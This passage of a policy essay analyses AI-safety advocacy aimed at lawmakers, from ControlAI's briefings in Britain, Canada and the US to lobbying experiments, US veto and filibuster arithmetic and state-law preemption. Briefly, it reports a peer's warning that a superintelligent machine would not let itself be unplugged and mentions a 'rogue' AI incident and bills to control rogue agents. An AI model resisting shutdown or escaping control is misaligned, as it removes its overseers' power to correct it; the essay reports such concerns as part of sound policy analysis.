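Some supporters later did more than sign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the subject. In one, a peer warned that a machine more intelligent than people would not let anyone unplug it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The other concerned an international moratorium, and the peer who moved the motion named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties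 co-sponsored it.

In September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government declined. Labour members who signed were asking for something much more specific than the manifesto promise, and their own leaders did not want it. Signing the letter is therefore better evidence of conviction than signing the original statement, although fewer Westminster politicians signed the letter than had signed the statement by May.

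### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the same approach abroad. In Canada it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, with a single employee, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, leading the work. ControlAI says its representatives also appeared before four parliamentary committees. According to House of Commons records, Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's American work, told one committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil.

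The Canadian statement goes further than the British one by calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligent AI. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The list of supporters in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has only 13 entries, but one of them covers all Bloc Québécois MPs, so the total apparently counts that party's whole group. A party's endorsement may well be worth more than a similar number of individual signatures, because parties usually vote together, but it does not show that a briefing persuaded each member.

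In the United States, ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Most of the people briefed were staff. By May 2026, according to lgonza, the group had met 18 members in person and staff from more than 90 offices. ControlAI gives a total number of supporters for Britain but not for the United States. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had shared a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties.

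*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, reports that 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. That is about 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. The writer estimates that only about three members push for safety even when doing so hurts them.

### Weighing the signatures

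The lawmakers who accepted a briefing were not typical. ControlAI began by contacting all British lawmakers, according to Andrea Miotti (2026), but 42% of 140 briefings comes to about 59 MPs, fewer than one in ten of the 650 in the House of Commons. The others ignored the invitation, declined it or had not yet found a date. The success rate among lawmakers willing to spend 45 minutes on the subject is therefore weak evidence of how the rest would respond.

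ControlAI also had no comparison group. To measure a briefing's effect, it would have had to choose at random which lawmakers to invite and check how many of those not invited became supporters anyway. Some surely would have. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* credits the AI incidents of summer 2026, including the OpenAI breach, with catching lawmakers' attention. Miotti thought that an Anthropic engineer's resignation had made lawmakers around the world take notice.

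Prime Minister Burnham's case shows how hard it is to tell what persuaded a lawmaker. Around the end of November 2026, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for an international agreement to keep people in control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes this assessment to talks with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office under Burnham's predecessor, so it may also have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

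But news about AI reached legislators everywhere, and when lgonza and the co-author searched several major legislatures, they found no earlier coalition of lawmakers who had acknowledged the risk of extinction. One formed in Britain after ControlAI's briefings began, and another in Canada after briefings there. The search was not exhaustive, and the AI safety summit Britain hosted in 2023 might have made lawmakers there more receptive. Even so, the campaign probably led to many of these signatures, or at least hastened them.

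Almost all the numbers come from ControlAI or its allies. The supporters' names are public and so would be hard to invent, but the success rates depend on the group's own records of who attended and when. lgonza and the co-author declared a conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. They compared its recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 a year, and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, about 45.

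The comparison mixes very different commitments, from pledges to support particular legislation to membership of a discussion group. Recruiting lawmakers quickly also does not guarantee a law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, relied on letters from about 200,000 people as well as politicians' signatures.

A signature is also a much smaller commitment than a vote. Legislators sometimes endorse things without looking at them closely. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) gives the example of a resolution, meant by its sponsor as a prank, that the Texas House passed unanimously in 1971. It praised Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". ControlAI's supporters had usually heard an explanation before they signed, so their support deserves more weight than that. But they did not have to oppose their party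 in a vote, offend a local employer or choose between AI and another bill.

### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which legislators receive a message. If those legislators then behave differently from the rest, the message is the likely cause.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Each office received one of six messages, which offered a story, expert information or just background on the think tank. Half the messages presented AI as a matter of technological competition and half as an ethical matter. According to a summary by Schiff and Schiff, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition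 software.

Compared with the background message, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The researchers concluded that the two approaches worked equally well. The percentages are relative, so if ten offices in every hundred would have responded to the background message, a 34% increase would add three or four more. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen email can attract a legislator's attention to AI, but not that the email changed opinions or votes.

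The ethical messages did as well as the competitive ones. Offices in states with no AI legislation responded more often. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the offices that most needed help were not always the easiest to reach.

Other experiments have measured the public positions that legislators take. Zelizer, who worked for a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest) in an unnamed southern state, told the Niskanen Center about meeting some 75 legislators to brief them on real bills. A briefing raised the share who cosponsored (added their names in support of) a veterans' bill by about five percentage points. On average, nearly 10% of legislators in that state cosponsored such a bill.

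Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, then tested whether outsiders could have the same effect. Their first experiment involved 81 legislators in the same southern state. A caucus staffer briefed some of them, and a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, briefed others. Both gave the same information face to face. The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list but had no detectable effect on them. The staffer raised support by about four percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for the chance that he had been assigned some especially popular bills.

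In three further experiments in a northeastern state, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators information, and in one case also mailed it, and asked them to tweet in support of higher education spending. None of these efforts had a detectable effect either. Legislators who received the material in two successive years tweeted their support 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who never received it.

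Camp and colleagues also summarise two experiments by other researchers. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm and found that lobbying succeeded over dinner but not in the capitol building. According to *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, by Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues, one of these researchers was a partner in a lobbying firm.

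| Experiment | Method | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Emails to 7,300 offices | Clicks and webinar attendance | Up 34% with stories, 28% with expert information |
| Zelizer | Briefings by a caucus staffer, about 75 legislators | Cosponsorship | Up about 5 points |
| Yan | Phone calls to state legislators | Support for a bill | None from the interest group; some sign of an effect from constituents |
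| Grose and colleagues | Meetings over dinner or in the capitol | Public support for a budget item | Up 12 points, but only after social meetings |
| Camp and colleagues, southern state | Briefings, 81 legislators | Cosponsorship | None from the advocate; up about 4 points from the staffer |
| Camp and colleagues, northeastern state | Emails and letters, about 200 legislators each time | Supportive tweets | None in three experiments |

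ControlAI's staff most resemble the citizen advocate in these experiments, because they are outsiders who care about the cause and explain it in person. That comparison suggests their briefings would achieve little.

The comparison has limits. The advocate was assigned only 24 legislators, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Hardly any legislators tweeted about college funding, whether or not a lobbyist had written to them, and in the last experiment nobody in either group did. More importantly, these lobbyists sought support for ordinary bills that were already well advanced. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may matter more earlier, when it can put a subject on the agenda or shape a draft. ControlAI, by contrast, was introducing a subject that most of its audience had barely considered.

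Zelizer's results suggest how a campaign could succeed even if it persuades few legislators directly. Cues from colleagues determined many more of the legislators' positions than earlier research had indicated, and made briefings more effective. Rutgers (2024) describes findings that legislators with scientific training often act as trusted sources for their colleagues. This influence among colleagues matches the growth of ControlAI's coalition after its first 40 or 50 supporters. The early briefings may have mattered mostly because they reached a few members whom others trusted.

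Zelizer also found that information had the most influence on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. If the same is true of AI, briefings will work best on lawmakers who already favour regulating powerful companies or distrust new technology, and the success rate should fall as a campaign moves beyond them. In Britain, the rate has not obviously fallen yet.

### Busy offices and a distant problem

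Even a receptive lawmaker has few people to study AI. García Martínez found that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none.

Around 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI met in its first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many had used a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer considered ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a project if the AI posed an unacceptable danger.

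Some congressional offices in Washington were no better informed. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who found in December 2024 that staff in at least five offices were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data centre was. These are anecdotes from people who campaign on the issue, and knowledge has probably improved after two more years of news. But they show that an advocate may need to spend much of a short meeting on basics.

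Giving legislators more information will not necessarily help. Research that Zelizer reviews shows that they already face an overwhelming amount and don't know which sources to trust. They often have too little time to study even major legislation. In 2017, Senator Jon Tester complained that colleagues had given him a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. An office with so little time is unlikely to read a technical paper about AI alignment.

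AI also competes with other subjects for a place on the agenda. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators respond to local constituents and national politicians, and particularly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour politician who supported a ban on superintelligence blamed "competing priorities" for the British government's slow progress on an AI bill.

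Campaign donations can make it easier to meet senior officials. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings on behalf of its members. According to PoliSciData's summary, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the offices learned that the visitors were campaign donors. Kalla and Broockman note that the donors were not rich or famous. A campaign can still get meetings without donating, as ControlAI did in Britain, but they may be with more junior people.

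Lawmakers who are persuaded may still not know what they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask "what can I do about it?" An MP can press the council or the operator about a poor bus service, but cannot stop a training run in California. ControlAI now mentions possible next steps early in a meeting. A supporter can sign the statement, question a minister, speak in a debate, propose an amendment or recruit a colleague. One member can easily take any of these steps, but their effect depends on what many other people do.

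### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners disagree about how frank to be. Some would tell lawmakers from the start that AI could kill everyone. Others would open with harms people can already see, such as deepfakes, fraud or cyberattacks, and mention extinction later or not at all.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several MPs and staffers, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word anyway, and lawmakers signed. A milder statement might have attracted more signatures, but nobody offered one to a similar group of lawmakers.

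How ControlAI presents its claim that AI poses an extinction risk probably matters as much as the claim itself. García Martínez advises against just announcing it, because the listener will ask why and an unknown campaigner has little authority to answer. ControlAI's staff instead show the 2023 expert warning and the list of people who signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then explain the signatories' concerns. Some parliamentarians suspect that the executives are exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replies that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

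Supporters of frankness also argue that vagueness can defeat its own purpose, because a policymaker who hears only about "unacceptable risks" can agree politely and keep worrying about something else. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risks because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign. The essay still accepts that bluntness is sometimes a mistake in a first meeting, for instance when officials can support a useful measure without believing in catastrophe.

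British examples suggest that lawmakers can care about both extinction and the nearer harms of AI. In February 2026 a group of MPs wrote to demand strong AI regulation after tools had produced sexualised images on a large scale. Anneliese Dodds signed the letter (TheyWorkForYou, 2026) and also supports ControlAI's campaign. Sobel, who introduced the ban on superintelligence, chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants a broad AI law to deal with discrimination, loss of privacy and other threats to human rights. The law would have a single regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

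No experiment described here compares the two approaches directly. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators responded equally to ethical and competitive messages about AI, but neither message was about extinction. The public's reaction to extinction warnings may not predict how lawmakers react, since a lawmaker in a private briefing can ask questions and look at the evidence.

The better opening therefore depends partly on the law an advocate wants. Josh Hawley, who talked mainly about workers and children in 2023, later co-sponsored the bill for compulsory testing, so a lawmaker concerned about nearer harms can also support quite strong measures. But that concern can also lead to a law that doesn't restrict frontier development, such as a rule against sexualised images. ControlAI will not support data centre moratoriums because it thinks they do not address the risk of extinction. An advocate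 for incident reports or outside audits may never need to mention that risk, but an advocate for a ban on superintelligence has to explain it at some point, because deepfakes and fraud would not justify such a ban.

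## Why does concern among lawmakers so rarely become law?

An American bill can have majority support in both chambers of Congress and still fail, because a filibuster or a veto raises the number of votes it needs. An advocate who has persuaded 51 senators may need nine more to end a filibuster, or sixteen more to override a veto, and these are usually harder to convince than the first 51.

### The 60th and the 67th senator

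*Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, builds a theory of American lawmaking on this point. If all 100 senators stood in a line, from the one who most favours a bill to the one who most opposes it, the 60th would decide whether a filibuster ends and the 67th whether the Senate overrides a veto. Krehbiel calls these votes pivotal. The House has no filibuster, so its pivotal members are the 218th, who completes a majority, and the 290th, who completes the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

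Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the theory as four moves:

1. The median legislator, who stands in the middle of the line, proposes a bill or leaves existing policy alone.
2. The 60th senator decides whether to end debate and allow a vote.
3. The president signs or vetoes the bill.
4. After a veto, Congress can override the president with two-thirds of each chamber.

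At each step, people accept the bill only if it is at least as close to what they want as existing policy is. Suppose federal policy is at 0 on a scale from 0 (no federal limits on frontier AI) to 10 (a permanent ban). A senator whose ideal is 2 will accept any bill up to 4, because a bill at 4 is no further from that ideal than existing policy.

| Player | Ideal policy | Strongest acceptable bill |
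|---|---|---|
| Median legislator | 5 | 10 |
| 60th senator | 2 | 4 |
| 67th senator | 1 | 2 |
| President | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the median legislator wants a law at 5 on a scale of strictness, perhaps a licensing system. The 60th senator would block a vote on anything above 4. A bill at 4 would pass, but the president would veto it, and the 67th senator would refuse to override the veto. The strictest law that could survive is at 2, which might mean published safety plans and incident reports, even though most legislators want a much stricter one.

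Krehbiel concluded that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. When Congress does pass important laws, it usually does so with large majorities from both parties.

### The votes in the new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027. According to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, Democrats will hold 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Two House districts in Louisiana hold runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both.

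| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 260 | 56 |
| Republican seats | 173, with two undecided | 44 |
| Votes to pass most bills | 218 | 60 to end a filibuster, then a simple majority |
| Republican votes needed to pass | None | 4 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed to override | 30 | 11 |

Passing a bill in the House should be easy. Even with every member voting, the Democrats could lose 42 of their own and still have the 218 votes they need. Overriding a veto by President Trump would be much harder. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, it would still take about a sixth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators.

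A bill needs one more Republican vote for every Democratic senator who opposes it. If six Democrats voted no, supporters would need ten Republicans to end a filibuster and 17 to override a veto. Defections are quite likely on AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider: "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." It describes progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly members who would rather pace AI development than ban it, and others who want to start with disclosure rules that most people already accept.

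Some Republicans, however, would be more favourable to restrictions on AI than some Democrats. Josh Hawley, for example, has already co-sponsored a bill to require testing of frontier models. The senator who would supply the 60th vote therefore varies from bill to bill, and would probably be easier to win over for independent audits than for a ban on superintelligence.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He expected Republicans to defy Trump more readily after a heavy defeat, so four votes should be easy to find. He thought Trump might sign the bill because Trump hates losing and AI companies would soften their opposition.

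The National Law Review lists vetoes, the filibuster and Democratic disagreements as reasons many AI proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It considers measures on children's online safety and chip exports more likely to pass. Trump said in November that he expected to veto many bills, then start naming the changes he wanted after "a month or so" (Shutt and Figueroa, *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*).

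Hashim is right that four is a small number, but his forecast also depends on near-unanimity among Democrats and either Trump's signature or seven more Republican senators. An audit law could plausibly meet those conditions, but a general pause would need a much larger shift among Republicans than the election result alone provides.

Senate Democrats could instead abolish the 60-vote rule, because a simple majority can in effect override the Senate's rules. They would probably need 51 votes, since a Republican vice president would break a tie, so they could lose no more than five of their own. In *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, Greene (2026) found the party divided. Some senators blame the rule for blocking useful bills, while others think it encourages debate and gives the minority some power.

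The New Republic's *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* argues for changing the filibuster now, partly because doing so under a Republican president would look less like a power grab. But it acknowledges that Trump could veto the resulting bills. In the invented example above, abolishing the filibuster would not change the outcome, because the 67th senator would still limit the law to 2. Abolition would matter only if Trump would sign a bill that the 60th senator opposed, or once a more sympathetic president took office.

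### Chairs, leaders and must-pass bills

Magazinnik points out that Krehbiel's theory leaves out parties, interest groups and the majority's control of the agenda. A bill can have enough votes to pass and still fail because the majority party never brings it to a vote.

Committee chairs decide which bills get hearings and which move forward. The Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill has stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, is likely to take over as chair in January. She has published a framework that calls for enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, so a similar bill should at least get a hearing. Chairs can also pressure companies without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according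 to The National Law Review.

Party leaders control each chamber's schedule. The Senate majority leader's greatest power is probably deciding what the Senate votes on, as Blick's *Senator Chuck Schumer wird Mehrheitsführer im Senat* observes. The House speaker can choose to hold no votes at all. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, kept the House away from Washington for about eight weeks in the autumn of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*.

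The next House leaders have many other priorities. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day plan that centres on living costs, health care and investigations of the Trump administration. Hashim reports that Democrats have repeatedly called AI a top priority too, but an AI bill will still have to compete with health care for floor time.

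Congress has to pass some bills every year, such as those that fund the government and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Members try to attach other measures to these bills, because a president who dislikes an AI clause may not want to veto the whole defence bill over it. Supporters of the clause still have to bargain, since opponents can refuse to back the bill unless the clause is removed, and can attach clauses of their own.

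Another route is reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority. Schumer has said Democrats will use it if Republicans won't cooperate. They could use it to pass a tax on data centres, which Democrats on the tax-writing committees want to pursue, but a licensing system would probably not qualify as a budget measure. Trump could veto a reconciliation bill as well.

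Control of the agenda also explains Britain's inaction better than vote counts do. The government has enough votes to pass the frontier AI law it promised but has not introduced one, and Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence is unlikely to advance without government support.

### September 2026

Events in Washington in September 2026 show how these obstacles work together. House members had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence. On 9 September, Gottheimer and Lawler announced a bill that would ask a federal standards body to develop ways to find and control rogue AI agents.

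A researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him the same day. WLRN called this a rare meeting of minds, since the four men run competing companies.

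On Sunday, Speaker Johnson said in a television interview that AI legislation could not be rushed. On Monday, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The House had only that week left in session before the midterm elections.

The executives' agreement removed the common objection that the industry would not accept restraint, but it did not change who controlled the House timetable or who could veto a bill. Trump's opposition probably discouraged action well before any veto, because a Republican speaker has little reason to spend the last week before an election on a bill that divides his party from its president.

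The recess does not fully explain the delay. The July bills had already spent more than seven weeks in committee, and none had passed by early December, several weeks after the election. Even John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had made slow progress with his own AI safety bill. He first introduced it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in 2023, and in September 2026 they were still revising it with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Thune could schedule a vote when he liked, but the sponsors had not agreed on a text to vote on.

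### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the hardest part of any deal. In July 2025, a budget bill before the Senate contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban needed only a simple majority because the bill was moving through reconciliation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin may exaggerate the opposition, since senators gain little by defending a measure that is certain to lose, but the vote showed that support from the industry and the White House was not enough to make Republicans vote for preemption.

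Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The order gave states a reason to hesitate but could not repeal their laws, and New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws anyway.

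*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a specialist in AI law, calls the draft Great American AI Act a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte and Trahan published the draft in June 2026. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the ten-year moratorium, accepted federal audits and incident reports. In return, Trahan, a Democrat who had long wanted more oversight, accepted a three-year override of any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

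Much of the trouble came from the wording of the override. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its label, as the Supreme Court did when it overturned California's ban on selling certain meat. Federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government, and the sales ban in effect regulated them. On that reading, the draft would cancel far more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would almost certainly cancel a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, and perhaps many state rules on children's chatbots.

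Observers disagreed even about what would happen to the frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's audit law would survive, whereas Bullock read the bill as overriding it.

Opposition to the draft was broad. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" because they saw it as a gift to a few huge companies. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". The industry wanted preemption but disliked what the draft required in exchange, and the trade group NetChoice warned that the audits could expose trade secrets.

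Blair Levin, a former official at the federal communications regulator, told Broadband Breakfast that he expected the deadlock to continue because Democrats would refuse to pass a bill that broadly overrides state law, and Trump was unlikely to sign one that leaves state law in place. The election has made a broad override even less likely, because Democrats no longer need to offer one to get a bill through the House. But it has not given Trump a reason to stop demanding one.

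### The case for one national rule

The argument for a single national rule is stronger than its critics usually admit. Companies sell the same model in every state, so fifty sets of requirements could impose large legal costs without making the model any safer. States also have far fewer resources than the federal government. Bullock opposes the federal draft's broad override of state laws, but doubts that Illinois can supervise a technically demanding audit system for companies in California. Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be as lenient as possible. Under the federal draft, an agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and police conflicts of interest.

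California's law has a similar weakness. A developer can comply by publishing a document that covers every required topic but reveals little. Bullock cites xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents.

These are strong arguments for a federal law, but most of them do not require Congress to cancel state laws. Federal auditors could work as well alongside a stricter California law. Preemption is needed only to resolve conflicting requirements, and for frontier developers the conflict is still small because the three states' transparency rules are nearly identical. It could grow if the states' rules diverge.

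Bullock most wants to protect those future laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and they may need stronger ones as models improve. A three-year override would stop states from acting in 2027, 2028 and most of 2029. If Congress then failed to update its own law, the country would still have a framework designed for 2026 models.

A narrower exchange looks more promising. Bullock thinks most AI safety advocates would support or at least tolerate a bill that replaced state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with equivalent federal ones and clearly left everything else alone. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, told Broadband Breakfast that preemption limited to safety testing might be politically possible. The earlier moratorium has made this harder. Joel Thayer, who heads a technology policy group, complained that opponents now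 label any such proposal "a gift to big tech" before anyone discusses what it would do. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier safety. The revision Trahan outlined in November would instead leave stricter state laws in force, which should please Democrats but could lead Trump not to sign the bill.

### Whether incidents open the way

Advocates often expect a frightening event to break this kind of deadlock. Two events in 2026 offer a test.

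In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock describes a remarkable change in Washington afterwards. After months of dismissing concerns about AI and national security, the administration set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models for offensive cyber abilities before release. Some senior officials discussed compulsory licences like those for medicines. Trahan said Mythos had persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act.

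On 12 June, the administration went further and used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreigners use Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Congress had passed no law providing for this. Bullock considers the legal basis questionable and notes that Anthropic had no formal chance to contest the decision beforehand.

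The July breach of Hugging Face brought a faster response from legislators. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that House members proposed the Kill Switch Act and the bill for independent audits within days. But the audit bill grew out of the June draft, and Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach gave lawmakers an occasion to bring forward ideas they already had and a vivid example to support them.

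The two incidents led to new bills, a new testing programme and a drastic order against one company, but no federal statute on frontier AI by December. Presidents can act alone, while a bill must get past committee chairs, party leaders and the pivotal senators. An incident raises the pressure on all of these people, but that pressure may fade before a bill can pass.

Executive action can reduce the chance of a law. In the earlier example, suppose the president responds to an incident by moving policy from 0 to 1. The 67th senator, whose ideal is 1, now has the policy he or she wants and will not help override a veto of anything stronger, so a law at 2 is no longer possible. The real effect may be weaker, since a senator might prefer a statute to an order that the next president can revoke. Unpredictable orders may also lead AI companies to want a law, because a developer that could lose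 its product overnight has some reason to prefer a fixed procedure, even a demanding one.

Two incidents are too few to show that incidents never produce laws. Neither caused known deaths, and both came shortly before an election, when Congress had little time. The National Law Review still treats a major AI incident as the event most likely to make comprehensive legislation possible. The events of 2026 suggest that an incident helps most when a bill is already written and its sponsors have agreed on preemption. Advocates who wait for a crisis to start drafting will probably lose the opportunity to the White House.

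### Whether delay is prudent

Johnson's view that AI legislation should not be rushed has a serious argument behind it. Legislators who regulate a technology early may misjudge which dangers matter, choose measurements that become outdated, or burden companies for no benefit. Colorado passed an early law against algorithmic bias and has already replaced it with one that is less burdensome for businesses. If legislators wait, they can learn from experience and from other governments' mistakes.

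A mistake by Congress could last much longer than Colorado's. Senators can block a correction to a law just as they can block a new law, so a badly chosen definition might survive for years after everyone recognised the problem. The danger is greater if the law also stops states from trying something better.

But the slowness of Congress is also a reason to start early. Bullock argues that an agency needs years to hire experts and learn how to supervise complex technology, so the government cannot build this capacity in the weeks after a disaster. Even a rather ineffective regulator would give later officials staff and legal powers to work with. The pace of AI development strengthens both sides of the argument. Irwin and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in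 October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed a detailed rule goes out of date sooner, but waiting a year also means facing much more capable models without one.

The case for waiting is weakest for rules that produce information, such as requirements for incident reports and audits, because that information would help Congress write better laws later. An agency with the power to revise its standards can also correct many early errors without a new vote. The case is stronger for measures that depend on a permanent definition, such as a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban reply that legislators can amend an overly broad rule but cannot undo a catastrophe. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how likely and how near the catastrophe is, which is what they and Johnson disagree about.

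Congress delays partly out of prudence, but also because each party fears being blamed. Levin predicts that an AI market bubble will burst and that voters could blame whichever party had just regulated the industry, whatever the real cause. He describes the result as "a game of chicken", in which both parties want to appear concerned but neither wants to be held responsible for the consequences. Meanwhile, the administration can still regulate companies by deciding case by case, as it did with Fable, which AI models the public may use.

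## Do money and voters push lawmakers towards restraint or away from it?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake can often defeat a much larger one. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and would be worth $100 to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $26 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. But no individual would have a reason to spend more than $100 supporting the rule, and everyone would benefit even if other people did all the work. A company that spent $50 million fighting the rule would still save $1.95 billion if it won.

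If Olson is right, we should expect AI companies to organise early and well, and most people who would benefit from restraint to do nothing. His argument applies less well to elections, because voting takes little effort and a politician can win votes by opposing an unpopular industry. The November 2026 election was the first American general election in which AI groups spent heavily, so it offers a test of both points.

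### Lobbyists and super PACs

Technology companies including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, Quartz reported, citing the campaign finance group Issue One. By one count, about 3,570 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, more than six for each member of Congress. Both figures cover more than opposition to safety rules, because large technology companies also lobby about taxes and copyright, and some of the lobbyists presumably work for banks, hospitals or universities.

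The industry also turned to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a single federal law that overrides state rules on AI. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, lists its main donors. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million between them.

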